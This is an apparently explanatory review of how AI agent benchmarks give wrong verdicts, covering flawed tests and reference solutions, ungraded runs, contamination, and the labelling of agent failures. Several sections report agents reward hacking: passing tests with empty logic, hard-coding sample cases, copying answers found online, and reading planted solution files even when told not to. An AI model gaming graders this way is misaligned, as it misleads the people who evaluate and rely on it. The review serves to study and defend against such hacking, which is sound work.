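Low-coverage tests explain only some of these passes. The engineers labelled them the main flaw in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes were on tasks with a different main flaw. An agent can pass an overly strict test by following the project's naming habits, or by luck. It can also have learned the original solution, or find it during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to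 The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A few researchers have tried to count wrong verdicts directly. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a comparison by the company Datacurve, which drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and a newer benchmark, DeepSWE. It ran 10 model configurations three times on every task and had a model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct work 24 percent of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5 percent of the time. For DeepSWE the figures were 1.1 and 0.3 percent. It isn't clear whether the 24 percent is a share of the correct patches or of all patches. If it is a share of all patches, the tests rejected more than 24 percent of the correct ones. The comparison also assumes the judge is always right, so any mistakes by the judge would be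 counted as mistakes by the tests.

DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, which is roughly what OpenAI now recommends. *TestJack* (2026), a tool for auditing coding benchmarks, still found that 29 of the 113 prompts were underspecified. It counts a prompt as underspecified if it leaves out a requirement that most of the models with passing runs also ignored. Those runs passed the official tests, so this kind of gap needn't cause false failures, and the finding is compatible with Datacurve's low figures. It leaves open whether all of the passes were deserved.

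Others have tried to repair SWE-Bench Pro. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), 102 of the 119 tasks with publicly reported problems were revised for SWE-Bench Pro Verified, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) checked the whole set in two ways. A model compared every instruction with its tests and reference solution without running anything, and after a human check this flagged 161 tasks. Separately, four agent configurations attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. The maintainers repaired some of the 200 flagged tasks and discarded others, leaving 642 tasks in the set. Examining failures alone would have caught about a quarter of the 200.

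These teams had to search for broken tasks themselves partly because OpenAI published its totals but did not list the tasks it considers broken. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

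### Wrong reference solutions in τ-bench

The weak point in τ-bench is the reference solution, which sets the standard for the final database. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5 percent of the time, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Tasks in the second group probably have something wrong with them. Two model judges then assessed whether the agent in each run deserved to pass, using the full record of the run and the reference solution but not the verdict. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

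They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference solution conflicts with the airline's policy. Eight have ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight have database or grading errors, including a cabin upgrade tool that changes only the price.

Kirgis and colleagues measured the effect using the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. Averaged over the 13 models, this was 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound ones. These averages imply a chance of only 1.6 percent on the 25 flawed tasks.

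This doubling should be read with care because the search began with tasks that agents usually fail, and removing such tasks raises any score, whether or not they are flawed. In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon had already reviewed every airline and shop task by hand, which avoids this bias. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that review only after finishing their own work. The Amazon team corrected the reference solutions of 24 airline tasks and found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards the customer wants to use.

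One of the corrected tasks involves a delayed flight. The policy allows the agent to issue a compensation certificate only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation. The customer wants to do neither, yet the reference solution issues a $150 certificate. The test therefore fails agents that follow the policy and passes agents that issue the certificate, so a single wrong reference solution can produce both false failures and false passes.

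The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 airline tasks. Both flagged 20 tasks, and neither flagged 21. Kirgis and colleagues alone flagged five, and the Amazon team alone flagged four. Since each team flagged about half of the tasks, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so κ is roughly 0.64, which is decent but far from perfect agreement. At least one disagreement looks like an oversight, because the Amazon team did not flag a task with the same certificate problem as one that both teams flagged. Between 40 and 58 percent of the airline tasks have a flaw, depending on whether one counts the tasks that both teams flagged or those that either did.

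Some flaws don't change the verdict. One of the Amazon team's corrections to the shop tasks only deletes an arithmetic step from the reference solution, which doesn't change the final database.

Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of removing them, so their scores before and after the repairs cover the same 50 airline tasks. Each score is a model's average over three runs.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
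|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original tasks had hidden differences between models and lowered their scores. Some of the improvement may come from the longer customer instructions, which could make a task easier as well as clearer. In the shop tasks, where errors were rarer, scores rose by 3 to 9 points.

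HAL, the Princeton-led leaderboard, has since split the benchmark into two versions. HAL warns on the page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and it takes its main results from *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves those tasks out. Readers can compare an agent's scores on both versions, much as Ganhotra proposes.

### Runs that never reached the grader

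Even when a task and its grading rule are sound, the verdict can be wrong if the grader never runs. HAL tested nine models on the airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and the Generalist, meant for any benchmark. The Generalist scored much lower. HAL's leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed o4-mini on its high setting at 56 percent with Tool-Calling and 18 percent with the Generalist. A reader could reasonably have concluded that general-purpose scaffolds perform much worse on specialised work.

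In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced most of this gap to how the Generalist ends conversations. τ-bench grades a run only if the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist finishes its work, sends one last message and exits. The customer usually doesn't answer that message with a stop marker, so the run wasn't graded and HAL recorded a score of zero. τ-bench graded 98 percent of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51 percent of the Generalist's.

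HAL publishes its logs, so Liu could replay the Generalist's recorded actions in the same environment and apply τ-bench's own rule without rerunning any agent. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30 to 43 percent. Its 13-point deficit disappeared in the average over all nine models, although it still trailed on seven of them, down from eight.

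Much of that gain means less than it seems to, because on many of these tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that did nothing would pass. Liu applied that lenient rule to both scaffolds, so the comparison is fair, but a pass on these tasks doesn't show that the Generalist handled the customer well. The tasks that require a change to the database are better evidence. On those, the success rate rose from 28 to 33 percent, and in all 23 newly passing runs the agent had made the required change, although HAL had recorded the runs as failures.

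Liu found three other errors in HAL and in τ²-bench, and proposes an inexpensive check for each.

| Error | Extent | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| HAL stored ungraded runs as failures | About half of the Generalist's airline runs | Show the share of graded runs beside each score |
| HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice | Costs exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs | Add up only the outermost calls, and print the ratio between the two totals |
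| HAL's logs listed the grader's actions as the agent's | 68% of 2,334 airline records | Label every action with whoever took it |
| τ²-bench's re-grading command misread four older files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points | Name the grader's version, publish scores before and after, and stop if a replay goes too far off course |

The third error occurs because the grader replays the reference actions in the agent's environment, which records every action in a single list. In 58 records the agent called no tools, but the complete reference solution appears in the log as the agent's actions. Anyone who studied these logs or trained a model on them was therefore treating some of the grader's actions as the agent's.

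None of the four errors stopped the software. τ²-bench's re-grading command printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a score. The resulting numbers also looked plausible. HAL listed one run at $149.98 when the true cost was $74.99, and either is believable for 50 airline tasks. Liu also points out that each component was reasonable on its own. The problem came from combining a grader that runs when the conversation ends with a general scaffold that stops when its work is done.

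Even a correct fix to a benchmark's grading can change how models rank. When τ²-bench's developers fixed the grading of its banking tasks, they announced that old and new scores were not comparable. Re-grading the old runs moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors in their leaderboard within five weeks of Liu's report and added warnings to the site. The Generalist's scores are now marked as a lower bound. By early November the maintainers had not changed the scores or the downloadable logs, so anyone who copied the logs earlier has no way of learning about the problem. Liu therefore also suggests including a list of known errors in the archive.

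Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, because most interactive benchmarks grade a run when it ends and each new scaffold ends runs in its own way. The argument is plausible, but the evidence so far comes from two leaderboards, and nobody has surveyed the rest. Liu also had to correct the audit, because the first report used a simpler rule to decide which runs the grader had reached and misclassified 73 of the Generalist's runs.

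### Log analysis

People found most of these errors by examining the records behind the scores. Kirgis and colleagues call this *log analysis*, which they define as the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. They argue that no evaluation of agents is credible without it, and offer four principles for doing it well.

The first step is to decide what the analysis should establish, because this determines how much evidence it needs. Someone who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database should try to miss no cases, and can sort out false alarms by hand because there will be few. Showing that some habit makes agents more likely to succeed takes more evidence, since missed cases and false alarms can both distort the result.

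The second is to confirm that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke its instructions without seeing the complete instructions. Liu found the grader's actions in HAL's logs, so a log should also identify the author of every entry.

The third is to label runs with a written rubric and check the labels against people's judgement. An analyst starts with a broad question, reads some trajectories, and gradually turns the question into precise conditions. In the τ-bench study, the judge uses the rubric to check whether the run received a failing verdict, whether the agent kept to the written policy, and whether the agent did what the customer asked. The judge looks for a fault in the task, such as a reference solution that contradicts the policy, only if all three answers are yes. People should preferably check the labels on runs that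 were not used to write the rubric.

The fourth is to compare the labels with the verdicts. If agents try to cheat but nearly all of those runs fail anyway, cheating isn't inflating the score. Analysts can also calculate how much more often runs with a given behaviour succeed, controlling for differences between tasks and models. Kirgis and colleagues advise against claiming that the behaviour caused the success without an experiment.

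They also answer three objections, one of which is that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks so that nobody would need to read logs. They reply that agents will solve long tasks in ways no designer can foresee. HAL's ungraded runs support this reply, because a better set of airline tasks would have had the same problem.

Another objection is that only results matter, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. Kirgis and colleagues respond that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave later, under somewhat different conditions. In their airline study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed on all five attempts. But when simulated customers pressed for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The benchmark score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to an airline choosing between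 them.

The strongest objection to log analysis is that it relies on model judges, which can be wrong and must themselves be evaluated. Having a leading model read million-token trajectories several times is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more tasks or more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished record is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader.

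Their own figures only partly support this. The researchers' manual check found flaws in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of those but also 12 that the researchers considered sound, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 flawed tasks and nine sound ones. A model can also flag a defective task for the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports a test of automatic auditors on defects that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. Crediting an auditor whenever it flagged a defective task overstated the share of defects it had found by up to 54 percentage points. Models are useful for narrowing down where to look, as OpenAI used them on SWE-Bench Pro, but an error count based only on a model's flags is likely to be too high.

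The kind of error determines whether the money would be better spent on more runs. Extra runs reduce the influence of chance, but they repeat any fault in the setup. If HAL had run the Generalist ten times as often, about half of those runs would still have ended without a grade.

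## Can an agent pass without doing the task?

A grader can work as designed and still give an agent credit it hasn't earned. The model may reproduce a solution from its training data, or the agent may find the answer during the run. The agent may build something that works only on the examples it was given. It may satisfy the grader without doing the intended task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

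Some of these passes are correct. An agent that recalls a correct bug fix from training still produces working code, so that code should pass. But people use the score to predict how the agent will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which it can't solve by recalling a fix.

### Solutions remembered from training

SWE-bench's tasks come from public software projects, which many companies also use to train models. Exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions in training is called *contamination*. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. One task involves Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The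 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about that much in the previous six months.

OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the probed model to reveal what it had memorized. A judge model rated the contamination in each answer from "none" to "strong". Since GPT-5 could have given away the solution, a second judge checked the answers rated "strong" for leaks.

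All three models reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of both the description and the solution, including the line numbers of the change. Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

OpenAI didn't report how many tasks showed strong contamination, so we can't tell from the probe how much contamination raised scores. A model that recalls a fix when questioned also might not use it in a normal run. The Django run is more direct evidence because the remembered detail, which the tests require, appears in the model's reasoning. But GPT-5.2 seems to have drawn on Django's release notes, which are ordinary documentation.

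Contamination distorts results most when the tests are flawed. OpenAI found evidence that models that have seen a task in training are more likely to pass because they know details that the tests require but the task description omits.

### Answers found during the run

Kapoor and colleagues used a model to help search the logs of four of HAL's nine benchmarks. They found that many agents took shortcuts, such as looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and copying the answer. A grader that compares only final answers can't detect this.

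The scaffold can also be at fault. One scaffold for τ-bench had a data leak that invalidated its results. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak only after expensive runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their analysis.

On web tasks, it is hard to distinguish cheating from legitimate research. Agents are supposed to search the internet in GAIA and AssistantBench, so searching is not suspicious in itself, though a search for the benchmark's own name is suspicious.

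### Work that fits only the visible examples

Some tests give the agent a few sample cases to develop against, then grade it on different ones. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 such tasks, each to build or improve another agent. In ten of them, the coding agent started with an empty folder and a written requirement, such as building an agent that translates scientific PDFs. It could try its work on two sample cases, and its final score came from six unseen ones.

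Of the 50 runs on these ten tasks, 11 finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one of those 11 runs, the coding agent had written the two sample cases directly into the code.

A gap like this can have causes other than the agent fitting its work to the samples. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists harder hidden cases and random noise among them. The unseen cases in AgentSWE deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the samples leave out. Many runs also crashed or ran out of time. Wang and colleagues traced 270 executions on unseen cases and found that 58 percent failed a basic validity check, nearly always for one of these two reasons.

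In five other tasks, the coding agents had to improve an agent that already worked. These tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the sample and unseen cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the samples and 1.8 on the unseen cases. Some of this gap is probably luck, since the harness kept whichever version had scored highest on the samples. But Wang and colleagues read the trajectories and found work tailored to the samples in 14 of the 25 runs. One agent built with DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to match each task to prepared instructions for the types it had seen. Its score rose by 59.4 points on the samples and fell by 15.1 on the unseen cases.

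To separate fitting from difficulty, *OWE-Bench* compares the agents' gap with that of a good fixed design on the same cases. On a task about concrete buildings, the agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases.

An agent can also fit its work to the sample cases through carelessness. In the same benchmark, sample scores were the worst predictors of hidden scores on seven tasks. In five of these, the agent's main failure was never testing its work on cases like the hidden ones.

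### How many graders can an agent fool?

Three papers from an overlapping group of researchers count the terminal tasks whose graders an agent can satisfy by a shortcut. They are *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, April 2026), *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers told an agent to pass each task without doing it, and hid the grader's code from the agent. A model judge then decided whether each passing run was a hack or an honest solution. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks where the judge had found a hack, and found no mistakes.

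| | April | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Runs judged to be hacks | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |
| Hackable tasks, all benchmarks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| Hackable tasks in SETA, the largest benchmark | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| Hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 of 89 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |

The difference in tasks examined is easy to explain. Some of the benchmarks share tasks, and the June figure counts 108 of them twice.

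The jump from 13 to 47 is harder to explain, and none of the papers gives a reason. The June and October papers report the same three models, 4,848 passing runs and 3,632 hacks, which rules out newer models or more testing. Both papers also remove duplicates from the Terminal-Bench family, and its total still rises from 85 to 171, so shared tasks can't be the cause. A looser standard of proof is possible, since the April work first found hacks in 395 tasks and confirmed 331 of them in a second round. But that should also have raised the count for SETA, which stayed at 238, and the October total is higher than even 395.

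Until someone explains the change, the lower count for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is better supported, because the April dataset includes the hackable tasks and the runs that exploited them. But that count is probably too low for current models. In a later experiment by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 found a shortcut in 89 of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks within three attempts. That is more hackable tasks than the June audit found in the whole Terminal-Bench family, although the researchers had picked tasks that a weaker model could already hack.

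An agent that is trying to cheat can greatly inflate its score. The April dataset contains 6,289 runs by agents that were told to cheat. The graders passed 77 percent of them, but only 19 percent were honest solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in almost half of its passing runs despite the instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 1,533.

These figures come from attacks on weak graders, so they don't show how often agents cheat without being asked to. On that question, Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 METR finding that OpenAI's o3 hacked the grader in 30.4 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

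### Environments that detect shortcuts by rule

Both the audits and METR's work depend on someone judging whether a run was a hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting shortcuts in the environment. In one version, the agent plays a word game or puzzle and has access to files, one of which contains the answer. If the agent opens that file, the software records a hack.

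One study tested 12 models on 21 games with four kinds of planted shortcut. On average, a model used a shortcut in 17.2 percent of its trajectories, each of which consisted of three consecutive games. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 8.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 28.5 percent. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under that kind of pressure.

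When a model kept its memory from one game to the next, it almost always cheated again after cheating once. Habit may be only part of the reason, since the model already knew where to find the answer.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 terminal tasks. They gave each environment a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, along with a note describing the folder's contents. Five agents attempted every task under each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs.

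With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5 percent of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced the rate to 15.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0 percent for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8 percent. When the instructions explicitly banned reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, but Gemini still did in 16.3 percent of runs.

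The rates without a warning are the hardest to interpret, because a programmer who finds a folder of tests would normally read it, and some agents may have seen nothing wrong with doing so. After one such run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, but the rule counts this the same as a concealed hack. The runs with a warning are therefore better evidence of cheating.

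The rule also misses every shortcut that the researchers didn't plant, so the true rate of reward hacking may be higher. And since the planted files are leaked answers, the results are better evidence about looking up answers than about other ways to satisfy a grader. Hacking rates also vary so much between tests that a model's rate means little unless the test is named. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the task's description, the four models tested did so on 78 to 100 percent of tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same models cheated at most 2 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the terminal tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench.

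### Remedies

OpenAI recommends having experts write new tasks and keep them private, as in GDPval. An agent can't remember or look up an answer that was never published. However, keeping tasks private doesn't fix weak graders, and it makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Many of the faults in τ-bench and HAL were found because the tasks and logs were public. For benchmarks that must be public, OpenAI suggests password protection and *canary strings*, which are unique marker texts that let developers filter a benchmark out of their training data.

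Loosening tests that demand unstated details would reduce the advantage of memory. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, on tasks whose tests were flagged as too strict, 61 percent of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed the relaxed tests.

Evaluators can also restrict internet access. This stops agents from looking up answers online, but it rules out tasks that need the web and doesn't remove answers already in the environment, such as those in a project's version history. Blocking only the sites that host the benchmark is a reasonable compromise, but an incomplete one, because copies may exist elsewhere. The restrictions also have to be secure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

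A model judge can look for cheating in the trajectories. In an experiment by Bercovich and colleagues, the judge caught 82 percent of the hacks with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs. It caught 44 percent when they removed the agents' reasoning and comments and left only the actions and results, so evaluators who can't see a model's reasoning will miss more hacks.

The most thorough remedy is to repair the graders, but a repaired grader may also reject valid work. Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs with three agents. One attacks the grader, another fixes the weaknesses this exposes, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that it is still possible. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the repairs cut the success rate of attacks by a stronger model from 39.2 to 16.7 percent, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent.

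They also ran an experiment on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips. Instead of running the honest agent, they only checked that the stored reference solution still passed. The final grader blocked every attack in the test but also rejected every honest attempt. After a model relaxed two of the new rules, 92 to 98 percent of honest attempts passed, and the attacks still failed.

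The October version has stricter checks. A model checks whether each repair changes what the task requires, the harness replays known honest solutions, and a fresh agent attempts the task without hints. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as both the honest agent and the attacker.

| Grader | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded |
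|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% |
| Moved to a separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% |
| Repaired, with all three checks | 91.2% | 12.1% |
| Repaired, without the checks | 71.2% | 7.5% |

Moving the grader out of the agent's reach prevented more than half of the successful attacks without apparent harm to honest work. The remaining repairs cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees, which is little for a benchmark that people use to compare leading models. Even after the repairs, 63.1 percent of attacks succeeded when the attacker could read the grader's code. Some tasks can't be repaired this way because honest and dishonest work leave the machine in the same state.

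Repairs also make old scores out of date, so Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show what needs redoing. A change in the first number means that evaluators must rerun the agents, and a change in the second means that they only need to regrade the old runs.

### Is an unforeseen shortcut a sign of ability?

Most of the shortcuts in the audits were crude. In 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks, the agent submitted work that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Some other shortcuts took detailed knowledge of operating systems, and an agent that finds one of those has arguably shown real skill.

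The games also provide some evidence that how often a model cheats has little to do with its ability. Roth and colleagues calculated how often each model won when it didn't cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate, 58.3 percent, and one of the lowest cheating rates. Grok 4.1 Fast cheated three times as often and won 50.7 percent of its games without cheating. Across all 12 models, the correlation between cheating rate and this win rate is about 0.3, and it almost disappears when the weakest model is excluded. The comparison is imperfect because models cheat more in hard games, so the games without cheating tend to be easier.

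The objection holds for agents that reach the intended result in an unexpected way. When Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, the customer got a better flight, which is a good reason to change the reference solution. But a program that passes the tests without any real logic is useless to its user. Anyone who wants to measure how well an agent finds weaknesses, perhaps for security work, can ask it to look for them, as the auditors did, and report the result as a separate score.

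## How do people label the cause of a failure?

A developer can't tell from a failing verdict what to repair, even when the verdict is correct. Suppose an airline agent should have moved a customer to the Tuesday flight, and the final database still shows the Monday one. The agent may have misread the search results, the booking tool may have been offline, or the customer may never have mentioned Tuesday. Each fault needs a different repair, but τ-bench would score all three runs 0.

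Someone therefore has to read the trajectory and label it. There are three things to record:

- The *failure category* is the kind of error, such as misreading a tool's output.
- The *responsible component* is the part of the system that made the error, such as the model, a tool or, in a team of agents, one particular agent.
- The *failure step* is the point in the trajectory where the error happened.

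A developer needs counts of each failure category over many runs to decide what to work on next, but knowing which component caused the failure, and at which step, is more useful for fixing a single run.

### How researchers build a taxonomy

Many researchers borrow a method from sociology called *grounded theory*, in which they develop categories from the material, because with a list written in advance they would tend to find only what they expected. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with failed runs from three sources. GPT-4o attempted τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and failed 39. Another 42 failed runs came from Flash, a system that diagnoses recurring incidents in cloud services, and 44 came from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks directed by an "Orchestrator".

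Three annotators worked through the runs as follows:

1. *Open coding.* They read each trajectory step by step and wrote a short, concrete description of every failure, including those the agent later recovered from.
2. *Choosing the critical failure step.* In each run, they picked the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover.
3. *Merging.* They reused old descriptions where they could and grouped related ones into broader categories.
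4. *Saturation.* They continued until new trajectories stopped producing new kinds of failure.
5. *Closed coding.* They froze the definitions, labelled the remaining runs with them, and relabelled the earlier ones.

In one Magentic-One run, the annotators marked 22 failures. Many were described as "WebSurfer did not get information for specified date" and categorized as not following instructions. Others concerned the Orchestrator's repeated attempts to get the answer by email and were categorized as misunderstanding the user's goal.

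Some categories overlap, so the taxonomy comes with a checklist of yes/no questions. For example, an agent may skip a required step because it ignored its instructions while pursuing the right goal, or because it was pursuing the wrong goal. One question is whether the agent's goal matched the user's, which separates these two cases.

Freezing the definitions makes early and late labels comparable. It also lets researchers test the categories on unfamiliar runs. Barke and colleagues did this with 45 more runs from two existing collections. The categories seem to transfer well, since the published shares account for 44 of the 45, but two-thirds of these runs fell into the two broadest categories, which would fit many kinds of mistake.

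### Do annotators agree with one another?

A taxonomy is of little use if two people would label the same run differently. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and which they also use for graders. Suppose annotators A and B both label the same 20 failed runs, using three categories.

| | B: misread output | B: ignored instruction | B: other | Total |
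|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misread output | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| A: ignored instruction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| A: other | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 7 + 5 + 4 = 16 runs, or 80 percent. Both use the first category for 40 percent of runs, the second for 35 percent and the third for 25 percent. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5 percent of runs. So κ is (0.80 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345), or about 0.69. All four disagreements in the table involve "ignored instruction", so that definition should be more precise.

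For AgentRx, all three annotators labelled 30 runs from the three original sources. The κ values for the three pairs were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, and Barke and colleagues report a mean of 0.89. Averaging over pairs probably makes little difference, since *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which had four annotators, found that the pairwise averages closely matched Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement among more than two annotators.

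The sample is a bigger limitation. If the 30 runs had the same mix of categories as the three sources overall, chance agreement was about 18 percent and each pair disagreed on only two or three runs. Two more disagreements would have lowered κ by about 0.08. The test also left out the 45 runs from other collections, where agreement may be lower. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.88 for its own taxonomy, but 0.79 on systems that were not used to build it.

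Larger tests take a lot of time to label. Each run took between 20 and 24 minutes, so labelling all 170 runs once comes to 62.5 hours. Having three people label every run would take nearly 190 hours in total.

### What went wrong in AgentRx's runs

Each run received one category, based on the error at its critical failure step. The table shows the percentage of runs in each category for the three original sources.

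| Failure category | Meaning | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan not followed | Right goal, but the agent skipped, reordered or added steps | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 |
| Invention of information | The agent relied on something with no basis in the evidence, or left out something relevant | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Invalid invocation | The agent sent a tool a malformed request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
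| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from what a tool returned | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the user's goal or constraints | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Under-specified intent | Necessary information was missing | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do what the user asked | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or a website's access rules blocked the agent | 0 | 0 | 20.5 |
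| System failure | A tool or service was unreachable | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 |

Misreading tool output and not following instructions are common in all three sources. Some differences between the sources are consistent with the agents' tasks. Magentic-One browses the open web, where sites can refuse automated visitors, and Flash depends on live cloud services that can go down. But the sources differ in both scaffold and task, so the table can't show which one causes a difference. The samples are also small enough that a single run changes a percentage by more than two points.

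A malformed tool call is the critical failure in none of these 125 runs and in only one of the other 45. Agents can usually recover from such a call because the tool returns an error message. An annotator who labelled the first error in each run would probably find many more malformed calls.

### The first error or the first unrecoverable error?

In this invented run, a customer wants to exchange a jacket.

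| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks to exchange a blue jacket for the same jacket in size L. |
| 2 | The agent calls the order lookup without an order number, and the tool returns an error. |
| 3 | The agent finds the order through the customer's email address. |
| 4 | A product lookup lists size L in black only. |
| 5 | The agent misreads the list and says that blue is available in L. The customer agrees to the exchange. |
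| 6 | The agent exchanges the jacket for the listed item, which is black. The shop allows one exchange per order. |
| 7 | The customer says thank you, and the run ends with a failing verdict. |

The first error is the malformed call at step 2. The agent recovered from it at step 3, so avoiding it would not have changed the result. The first error the agent did not recover from is the misreading at step 5. The two definitions give different steps and different categories, so a chart of failure categories depends on which definition the annotators used.

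Barke and colleagues define the critical failure both as the first "unrecoverable" one and as the earliest from which the agent "does not recover", but an agent may fail to recover even when it could have. On a strict reading of "unrecoverable", the critical failure is step 6, which made recovery impossible. At step 5 the agent could still have checked the colour before acting. Whether an agent could have recovered depends on what would have happened in runs that never took place, so some researchers rerun the agent from a chosen step.

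Two teams disagreed about the cause of one failure in Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the responsible agent and step. Barke and colleagues also labelled 44 Magentic-One runs from this collection for AgentRx. In one of them, the agents needed information from online documents. Who&When's annotators blamed step 3, where the web-browsing agent, WebSurfer, couldn't reliably open the documents. Barke and colleagues point out that the Orchestrator got past this by giving the job to another agent, FileSurfer. They chose step 33, where FileSurfer tried to read a PDF from a path that did not exist, after saving it elsewhere.

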